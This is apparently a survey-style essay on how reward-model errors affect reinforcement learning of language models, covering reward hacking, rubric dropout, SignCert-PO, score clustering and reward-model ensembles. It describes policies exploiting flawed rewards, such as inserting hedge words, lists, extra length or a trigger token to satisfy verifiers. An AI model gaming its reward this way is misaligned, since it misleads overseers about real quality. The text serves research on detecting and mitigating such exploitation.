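A model can't learn a general habit from some systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied MBPP, a set of Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks raised the training reward by about 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that false positives did not grow over 800 steps. This is probably because each leak is specific to one problem, so a wrong program that passes one problem's tests doesn't help the model pass another's.

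### Slightly changing one of several reward models

Real reward models have many biases at once, so experimenters also compare policies trained on different versions of a reward model. Xu's retraining experiment with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model used separate reward models for safety, human-values and general prompts. Only the safety reward model differed between the first two runs.

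This is the right kind of comparison for measuring policy sensitivity, but it lacks repeated seeds and doesn't report how large the change to the reward model was or which responses gained or lost reward. The change may have been close to random, or it may have favored a particular way of refusing. Scoring one shared set of responses with both versions of the reward model would have shown which, without any further training.

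The third run left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Such prompts may push the model toward both helpfulness and caution, so removing them could plausibly shift the policy. But removing prompts usually also changes which prompts share a batch and the order in which they appear, much as a new random seed does. A control that removed 200 randomly chosen prompts would help separate these effects. The change in data might also amount to either a small or a large change in the effective reward, as Xu notes about someone else's experiment on data mixtures.

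The size of the reward change is known for a length-control experiment that Xu takes from Aggarwal and Welleck. A correct answer received a reward of 1, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the response missed the requested length, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3. The trained model followed the requested lengths closely without losing accuracy at mathematics. The designers wanted the policy to learn this penalty, but a similar preference that entered a reward model by accident could presumably change response length just as much.

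### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. Its theory covers policy-gradient training on a single prompt. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, training changes each response's logit (its unnormalized log-probability) at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common response with a modest advantage can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response with a large advantage.

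One of the simulations has five possible answers. The best answer has a correct reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 percent. A mediocre answer has a correct reward of 0.8 and starts at 50 percent, and three bad answers have a correct reward of −1 and start at 15 percent each. The table shows the results of applying the rule with the correct rewards and with each of three possible errors.

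| Scores | Average score | Rate for the misjudged answer | Rate for the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | (mediocre answer: +0.40) | +0.05 |
| Mediocre answer scored −1 | −0.90 | −0.05 | +0.095 |
| One bad answer scored −0.5 | 0.075 | −0.086 | +0.046 |
| One bad answer scored 0.8 | 0.27 | +0.080 | +0.037 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, and the best answer's probability falls at first. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best one is rare enough. Scoring the mediocre answer −1 is a beneficial error because training then moves directly toward the best answer. The benefit takes time, and in this example the true average reward dips slightly first.

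Scoring a bad answer −0.5 is benign because the score is still below average, so the answer keeps losing probability. Scoring it 0.8 is harmful because the policy may stall on it. If the bad answer scored higher than the best answer, further training could lead to reward hacking.

Errors on very rare responses are also benign in this theory, but only for a limited time, because the theorem requires the misjudged responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. The theorem is therefore consistent with the closed-form result that an overrated rare response can eventually dominate.

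An experiment on partial credit shows why a beneficial error is also risky. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, one much easier than the other. Giving half a point for each constraint sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both led it to learn both in about half the runs and neither in the other half. The outcome varied even with a fixed seed.

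### Do harm-weighted accuracy scores predict the result?

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts all misranked pairs equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores a misranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the better response scores 0.2, the worse one 0.4 and the policy's average is 0.6, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version. They also tried weighting both measures by how likely the policy is to produce the responses, adjusted for length.

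To test the measures, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using three seeds per combination and a separate reward model as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, and weighting by probability did not consistently help. Accuracy predicted the gain even less well when it was measured on a standard benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of the training prompts.

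For Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model with the lowest ordinary accuracy (77.8 percent) produced the second-largest gain, 0.329, while the most accurate one (86.4 percent) produced a gain of 0.278. The standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.018, so baseline variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

The same reward model can also improve one policy and badly damage another. The reward model internlm2-1_8b ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly for both Llama models, but it raised the 3B model's gold reward by 0.220 and lowered the 1B model's by 1.945. Harm-aware accuracy did little to predict this drop. It was 85.0 percent for the 1B model, while at least four reward models with lower values produced gains of 0.35 to 0.42. These measures might help narrow a list of reward models, but they cannot replace retraining the policy.

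### Does exploitation require a fixed error?

If a policy exploits an error because the same shortcut raises its reward at every step, changing the reward from step to step should make the error harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rubric Dropout* with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks for each response. At every training step, they removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

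They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with an inexpensive judge, then scored them on separate test questions with a stronger judge from another developer, which served as the gold standard. Without dropout, the 8B model's medical gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 percent. The table shows average gold scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

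| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues trained only one model twice, the 4B medical model with 50 percent dropout. The second run scored 23.1, which is 3.1 points below the first and erases the apparent gain of 3.0 points. The other medical gains are all smaller than that 3.1-point difference. The 8B science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are more convincing, but their uncertainty is unknown without repeated runs.

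Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the 8B science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 18.0 points at 30 percent dropout and 16.4 at 50 percent. Exploitation therefore does not seem to require the same criterion to count at every step.

This may be because dropping half the criteria halves the average reward both for a shortcut that satisfies one criterion and for an honest improvement that satisfies one, so their relative value stays the same. The judge also still makes the same mistake whenever that criterion is kept. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues think this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they offer the explanation as an intuition.

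Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If two criteria test for the same thing and dropout removes each independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. They report higher gold scores in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, 25.9 against 23.1, comes from the later of two 4B medical runs for each method. In the earlier runs, group dropout scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2.

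Replacing the flawed judge at some steps is a stronger intervention because it removes the error completely at those steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their altered verifiers with the exact one. Using the exact verifier once every ten steps was enough to bring the plateauing runs close to normal, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers.

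## Perturbing the reward model's weights instead of retraining

Perturbing the reward model takes much less compute than retraining because it keeps the policy fixed. The experimenter samples responses, slightly changes the reward model's weights or internal calculations, and checks whether the scores would still push the policy in the same direction. This measures the training signal's sensitivity rather than the policy's, so showing that a fragile signal leads to bad training requires separate evidence.

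### The smallest weight change that flips an advantage

Ono and colleagues perturb only w, the weights of the reward model's head. If h is the vector of a response's features (its internal representation), the response's advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. If the weights change by a vector δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄), so a change of length ε moves it by at most ε times the distance between h and h̄. The smallest weight change that can flip the sign therefore has length

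radius = |A| / distance.

This is the sign-preservation radius. The original GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs, so the same radius applies.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.4, but the first is at a distance of 8 from the group mean and the second is at a distance of 2. Their radii are 0.4/8 = 0.05 and 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the smallest weight change that can reverse the sign of the first response's advantage is a quarter of the size needed for the second.

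Because the advantage is a dot product, the radius also equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. Doubling every weight in the head doubles every radius without making any sign more reliable, so radii from different reward models are comparable only after dividing by the length of w. Scale can mislead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measured a radius in units of reward and found a larger value for plain PPO than for its own, more cautious method, a difference it attributes to PPO's sensitivity to large reward signals.

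A small radius means that a sign-flipping error exists nearby, but that error may still be unlikely. The reward model that Ono and colleagues examined most closely has 2,048 features. With that many, a random weight change of length 0.08 would typically move the first response's advantage by about 0.014, while the worst change of that length would move it by 0.64.

Estimating how likely a flip is requires the preference data, which show how tightly the comparisons constrain the weights in each direction. Ono and colleagues derive a version of the radius that divides the advantage by its estimated standard deviation. A ratio of 1 implies a 16 percent chance that the advantage has the wrong sign, and a ratio of 2 implies a 2.3 percent chance. Ono and colleagues use the simpler radius because developers who take a reward model from someone else often lack its training data.

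Perturbing only the head also makes responses look more stable than they are. Changes to the rest of the network can alter the features, and to a first approximation the radius for all the weights is never larger than the radius for the head. Calculating the radius for all the weights requires a separate gradient for every response, which quickly exhausted the available memory.

### Turning the radius into a training rule

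SignCert-PO, the training method that Ono and colleagues built on the radius, replaces each advantage with its worst value under any change to the head of length up to ε. This is the same as multiplying the advantage by

1 − ε/radius.

With ε = 0.08, the first response in the example gets a weight of −0.6 and the second gets 0.6. Their advantages become −0.24 and +0.24, so training makes the first response less likely and the second more likely, even though the reward model scored them equally.

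The method chooses ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, q, has a radius smaller than ε and therefore a negative weight. In the most successful experiment q was 0.4, so training pushed 40 percent of responses in the direction opposite to the reward model's signal.

These reversed pushes can be strong. A positive advantage becomes A − ε × distance, and a negative one becomes A + ε × distance. At a distance of 8, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −0.63 and one of −0.01 becomes +0.63. A reward difference of 0.02 therefore changes the update by 1.26, which is 63 times its effect in ordinary training. For responses close to the group average, SignCert-PO makes the update more sensitive to small reward errors. If the signs of these small advantages are nearly random, many of the pushes should cancel, as random flips do. Setting negative weights to zero would remove the jump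 where the advantage changes sign.

### Why one shared worst case is less informative

An earlier method, AdvPO, also looks for the worst change to the head, but it applies one change to all responses. It searches for the head weights that give the current policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, then trains the policy against those weights (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*). The preference data determine how far the weights can move, with larger changes allowed in directions that the comparisons covered poorly.

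A single change to the head has only one direction. If the first response in the example differs from the group at a right angle to that direction, its advantage doesn't change, even though another change of length 0.05 would flip its sign. Meanwhile, a response with a very reliable sign can lose a lot of reward because its features align with the shared change. The size of the correction depends on this alignment, so it cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. Looking for the change that minimizes the group's total advantage would not help either, since advantages sum to zero whatever the weights.

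The drawback of separate worst cases is that each one assumes different head weights, and no single reward model could have all those errors at once. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their version is more conservative than a shared one. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than earlier methods that penalize each response for its own uncertainty, and warn that too much pessimism can prevent training from finding a good policy. The separate version is better for ranking responses by fragility, but the shared version shows more realistically how wrong one reward model could be.

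On 100 summarization prompts, with GPT-4 and human annotators as judges, AdvPO's summaries won 75 comparisons with PPO's and lost 18. Much of that advantage seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74 to 17, and its margin over PPO shrank to 55 to 39 when PPO used the same reference responses.

### Does the radius predict errors?

To test the radius, Ono and colleagues drew eight summaries for each of 500 prompts and computed radii from the reward model's head alone. They then added random noise to all the model's weights ten times and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between the radius and this stability was 0.72, compared with 0.67 when they instead added noise to the representation of the input text. The correlation for weight noise also stayed steady as training changed the policy.

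These correlations show that a calculation on the head can stand in for a broader perturbation. They are weaker evidence about whether the original signs were correct, so the researchers compared those signs with the signs from a larger gold reward model. The two agreed more often for responses with larger radii. Some of this agreement is expected, because a response that beats the group average by a wide margin is usually better than one that barely beats it.

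The distance in the formula therefore has to improve on using the size of the advantage alone. Across responses in one training run, the weights depended mostly on the size of the advantage, and the distance varied little. A version of SignCert-PO that ignored distance reached a win rate of 54.3 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the full method and 21.0 percent for plain training. With three seeds each, the 95 percent interval for the full method's 5.7-point lead is roughly 0.5 to 11 points, so distance probably helps, but most of the improvement over plain training doesn't require it.

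### Training with the radius

The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that the gold reward model ranked above a reference response. All entries are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations given for the trained policies.

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
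| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

SignCert-PO clearly helped in two of the six settings, both with small models whose win rate was low after plain training. The other gains were small or uncertain with three seeds, and Qwen2.5 1.5B did not improve on summaries. The calculation adds almost no time to a training step.

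The largest gain comes mainly from avoiding a late decline. With Pythia 1B, plain training peaked at 55.8 percent and then fell to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.0. Stopping plain training at its peak would have recovered about 35 points of the final 39-point gap, but finding the peak requires a gold reward. The result doesn't depend entirely on the gold model that labeled the training data. Gemma-3-27B, an unrelated judge, rated the SignCert-PO summaries above the references 43.7 percent of the time, versus 13.3 percent for plain training.

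The method did not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO.

They also chose each method's settings by its gold-reward win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold reward could not do. The win rate depends heavily on q. For Pythia 1B, it was 20.3 percent at q = 0.1 and 60.0 percent at q = 0.4. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task, it was 60.1 percent at q = 0.4, almost seven points below plain training.

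The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses would not have been a safe substitute for the gold win rate, because the reward model can stay accurate when the policy barely changes and improves little. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 increased that accuracy from 67.1 to 71.7 percent, while the win rate fell from 66.0 to 53.6 percent. In single runs with a Pythia 1B reward model that had overfitted a much larger dataset, q = 0.4 gave the highest accuracy of any setting (69.2 percent) and the lowest win rate (43.0 percent, against 64.1 percent for plain training).

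### Equal answers with unequal scores

The radius treats every advantage as having a correct sign. But when two answers are equally good, any difference in their scores is an error, and with a small β the policy can jump from one to the other. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure this error separately from ranking mistakes, using two probabilities:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε.
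- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers have scores within ε of each other.

A reward model with low specificity is oversensitive. Reward-model benchmarks rarely reveal this because most assume that one response is always better than the rest.

In their example, the prompt is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The table shows the scores that Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave to seven answers.

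| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the title together, but their scores differ by 6.5 points. Farah, who won with Cabal, scores lower than a wrong answer. On the full example, which has one more correct answer, the model's discriminative ability is 83.3 percent at a tolerance of 3 points, but its specificity is only 25 percent.

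Better ranking would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose answers fall into levels of quality, each level adds s points to the score, and the reward model adds an error of less than s/2 in either direction. The score ranges of different levels never overlap, so the reward model always ranks a better answer above a worse one. However, two answers of the same quality almost never get exactly the same score.

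If the errors are spread evenly over that range and ε is expressed as a fraction of s, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.1, this perfect ranker scores 81 percent of equally good pairs as unequal. A larger tolerance improves specificity but hides some real differences. The average of specificity and discriminative ability for neighboring levels never exceeds 5/6. With two quality levels, converting each score to 0 or 1 at a threshold halfway between the levels makes both measures perfect.

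The proof holds only if the errors are small compared with the differences in quality. In the Wimbledon example they are not, since the correct answers span 18 points and overlap with the wrong ones.

### Using dropout to group scores

Since nobody knows the quality levels in advance, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are close enough to treat as equal. They use dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, here 2 percent. They score the same response four times with different units switched off and use the standard deviation of the scores to estimate uncertainty. Unlike the radius, dropout affects more than the head, and its changes are random instead of the worst possible.

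For each pair of responses, the algorithm treats the two scores as independent and normally distributed and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a tolerance Δ. It then builds clusters in which every pair's probability exceeds a required threshold. It ranks the clusters by average score and uses the rank as the reward, so all responses in a cluster get the same whole-number reward.

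For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 points and the required probability to 80 percent. Suppose each Wimbledon score had a dropout standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure). Two answers could then share a cluster if their scores differed by less than about 7.6 points. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form the upper cluster, and the other four answers the lower one.

This clustering removes the small differences among the first three answers and stops the reward model from ranking Sock above Farah. But it gives Cabal and Farah the same reward as the two wrong answers. Before clustering, the reward model ranked the correct answer higher in nine of the ten pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. After clustering, it did so in six and tied the other four.

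The Ties part of RewardBench 2 consists of questions with several right answers, and it shows the same trade-off. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after clustering. The last column counts the prompts on which every good answer scored above every bad one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All good answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
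| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Viswanathan and colleagues emphasize that the average of the first two measures rose for every reward model. The values in the last column fell sharply because a prompt fails if even one good answer ties with a bad one. Which measure matters more depends on what happens in training.

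The dropout estimate may matter less than the tolerance. Results hardly changed when the researchers used between 3 and 12 dropout passes, even though three passes give a very rough standard deviation. They chose Δ and the required probability for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. The method may work mainly by rounding scores, with small adjustments for the measured uncertainty.

### Training on grouped scores

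In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues introduced a known systematic error into reward models through the training data. In most training pairs, one response followed precise instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10 or 20 percent, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

With 20 percent hedging pairs, policies trained on the original scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedges. Clustering the scores limited the hedging and preserved task performance across three runs. With 10 percent hedging pairs, the original scores still caused some decline. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10 percent but failed badly at 20 percent. Clustering can therefore suppress a small error that a policy would otherwise learn to exploit, at least when the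 main reward is much stronger.

In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models in the table, using two values of β and three seeds. Across three benchmarks, clustering improved the score by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other fourteen. With three runs per condition, a gap of one standard deviation is about 1.2 standard errors, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own. Ten clear gains and no clear losses are stronger evidence together, although the comparisons are not independent because they share training runs.

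The lack of clear losses also needs careful interpretation. On the mathematics benchmark MATH at β = 0.05, the average score with Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after clustering. One run had started answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3 and made the drop statistically unclear. The same failure occurred with unclustered rewards, so clustering may not have caused it. With Skywork V1 and GRM, the MATH scores rose by less than a point. Clustering made GRPO training about 15 percent slower.

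### Why a confident mistake looks stable

The radius and the dropout estimate describe small changes around one reward model, on responses that the current policy produces. They give no information about an overrated response that the policy has not yet sampled, and the experimenter has to recompute them as the policy changes.

Errors that every nearby version of the reward model shares are a more serious problem. Suppose a response should have an advantage of −1 but gets +2, at a distance of 4 from the group mean. Its radius is 0.5, so with ε = 0.08 SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 0.84 and still reinforces the response strongly. Clustering has the same weakness, since Djokovic and Farah are equally correct but their scores are 18 points apart, and the tolerance is 10 points.

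Some exploits look especially safe when judged by their radius. For a given reward model, the radius is largest when a response differs from the group exactly along the direction that the head rewards, which is also the direction in which a policy gains the most reward for a given change in features. If the head wrongly rewards length, for example, a response that differs from the others mainly in being longer will have a high score and a large radius. Experimenters can look for such mistakes by having people check responses with high scores and large radii, since a search for fragile scores would miss them.

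## Using disagreement among several reward models

Reward models trained for the same purpose rarely give a response the same score. The spread of their scores is an estimate of how much the reward could have differed by accident, so an experimenter can use it instead of an invented perturbation. Unlike dropout within one reward model, separate training runs can also produce models that have learned different things. But errors that all the models share produce no spread, and such errors appear to be common.

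### From a spread of scores to an estimated shift

The experimenter trains an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in some choice the developers had no strong reason to make one way rather than another. Changing the head's random seed and the order of the training data takes the least compute. Training each model on a different random subset of the comparisons also shows how much the results depend on which comparisons the developers collected. Starting each reward model from a separately pretrained language model takes far more compute, but it also varies the internal representations that the head uses.

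All the reward models then score the same responses. Preference training leaves each model's average score for a prompt arbitrary, so the experimenter subtracts that average and puts the scores on a common scale before comparing them. Otherwise, two models that rank every response identically can appear to disagree.

The difference between two models' adjusted scores is a reward perturbation δ. If each model's scores vary independently around the ensemble's average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.14. If that difference is also normally distributed and β is 0.1, the closed form puts the two optimal policies about 1 nat apart. The covariance of δ with a behavior such as length estimates how that behavior would change. Without the formulas, the experimenter can also have each reward model pick the best of n responses and count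 how often the picks differ.

### Agreement on test data, disagreement under optimization

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran this comparison with reward models built on the language model T5. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size.

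The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 percent on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The table shows how often two of them picked the same response out of 16. Random picks would match about 6 percent of the time.

| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining run | Summaries, different runs | Dialogue, same pretraining run | Dialogue, different runs |
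|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time at every size. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would have considerably understated how uncertain the reward was.

Two reward models can pick different responses that are equally good, so it helps to compare their scores as well as their picks. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models from different pretraining runs gave them 2.35. About 11 percent of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the scoring model had a different fine-tuning seed, and 24 percent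 when it had a different pretraining seed.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. Measuring the spread only on the reference policy's responses will therefore underestimate it for the trained policy.

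Averaging five reward models improved best-of-64 summary selection. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time when selection used a single model, 87.3 percent when it used the average of five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0 percent when the five differed in pretraining seed.

But some exploits survived because the reward models agreed on them. In the dialogue task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained a list. After training, the share was around 50 percent for the policy trained on the ensemble and for those trained on three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, all the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves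 less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

### Penalizing disagreement during training

Developers can also use the spread in scores to make the reward more conservative. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

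Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all give response B a score of 1.3. The mean favors A, 1.4 to 1.3. The lowest score favors B, 1.3 to 0.9, and so does the mean minus half the variance, 1.3 to 1.08. These two conservative rules prevent one model's outlying score from deciding the choice. If all five models had scored A around 3, all three rules would have chosen A, even if that score was wrong.

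Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the random seed used to initialize the reward head and the order of the training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

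In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward over that of single models by about 30 percent when the labels were clean and about 75 percent when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward still declined late in optimization when the members' scores were averaged, but not under either conservative rule. In PPO training, the conservative rules needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

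Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among ensemble members during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean reward, but only about 20 percent when the reward included a variance penalty. So optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses that some members overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

These results are more encouraging than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the mean usually did about as well as any conservative rule. The difference may come from the kind of error. Randomly flipped labels probably cause somewhat different errors in reward models with different seeds, which an ensemble can correct, but real human preferences can lead every model to the same shortcut. The gold-reward design also misses any flaw that the gold model shares with the proxies.

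### Ten reward models on one base

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten identically configured reward models that gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. On four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a response was mostly between 3 and 14. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across models, so the models differed by more than a constant.

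The ten reward models are less independent than ten separately trained models would be. The researchers partly trained one reward model based on Gemma 2B, froze everything below the head, and trained ten heads side by side, so only 20,480 weights could differ. The experiment is therefore similar to perturbing the head's weights, and the ten heads share any flaw in the representation. The variances are in the reward models' own units, so we cannot tell whether they are large without knowing how much scores vary across responses to the same prompt.

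Banerjee and colleagues then used the variance in training. Their version of PPO multiplies the log ratio in the KL penalty by the response's reward variance, so a high score has less effect when the heads disagree about it.

Weighting the penalty by variance slows the policy's movement on uncertain responses, and it can also shift probability toward more certain ones when rewards are equal. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, but variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the ordinary penalty leaves both at 50 percent. The weighted penalty raises the more certain response to 74 percent, because a log ratio below zero now gives a larger bonus on the uncertain response. The paper's formula for the optimal policy, π₀ e^(reward/(β × variance)) rescaled to sum to 1, does not account for this effect and is exact only when all the variances are equal.

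One test compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with ordinary PPO to 80 trained with a variance-aware version, using a separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B to score them. The average reward was about the same, at 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-aware version. But the variance across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share scoring below the reference policy fell from 29 to 5 percent.

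All 80 policies trained on the average of the same ten heads, so the spread of their results reflects baseline variation rather than the effect of switching to another reward model. The steadier results could also come partly from a stronger overall penalty, since multiplying the penalty by variances above 1 holds the policy closer to its starting point.

The method also reduced variation by factors of 2.5 to 9 in six experiments that used language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of scores, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. This made the reward errors random, so no shared error could appear.

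### Does disagreement point to errors?

A large spread would be more useful if it showed which scores were wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether it does, using summaries. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every pair and could compute each error exactly.

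The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement about a pair of summaries and its error on that pair was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By that measure, disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated overall. When it gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time, but the experimenter could not use this average calibration to find the pairs it got wrong.

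The weak correlation limited the practical use of disagreement. When Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, picking the pairs with the most disagreement produced a reward model no better than picking at random did. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model. The later results with separate pretraining runs support that explanation. Gleave and Irving also note that summarization is a narrow task, in which random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

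### The error that disagreement cannot measure

More varied reward models would help, but no ensemble can get around the underlying limit, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive. Let a response have true quality q, and let reward model j give it the score q + eⱼ, where eⱼ is that model's error. Suppose there are J reward models, each error has variance 1, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The ensemble's average score contains the average of the J errors. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

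error variance of the mean = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. The true quality cancels, because it is the same in every score, and so does any error that all the models share. The expected disagreement is

(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to 1, so disagreement measures exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. The rest stays in the reward that the policy optimizes.

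The table gives the results for four reward models. The effective number, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is how many independent models would have an equally accurate average.

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
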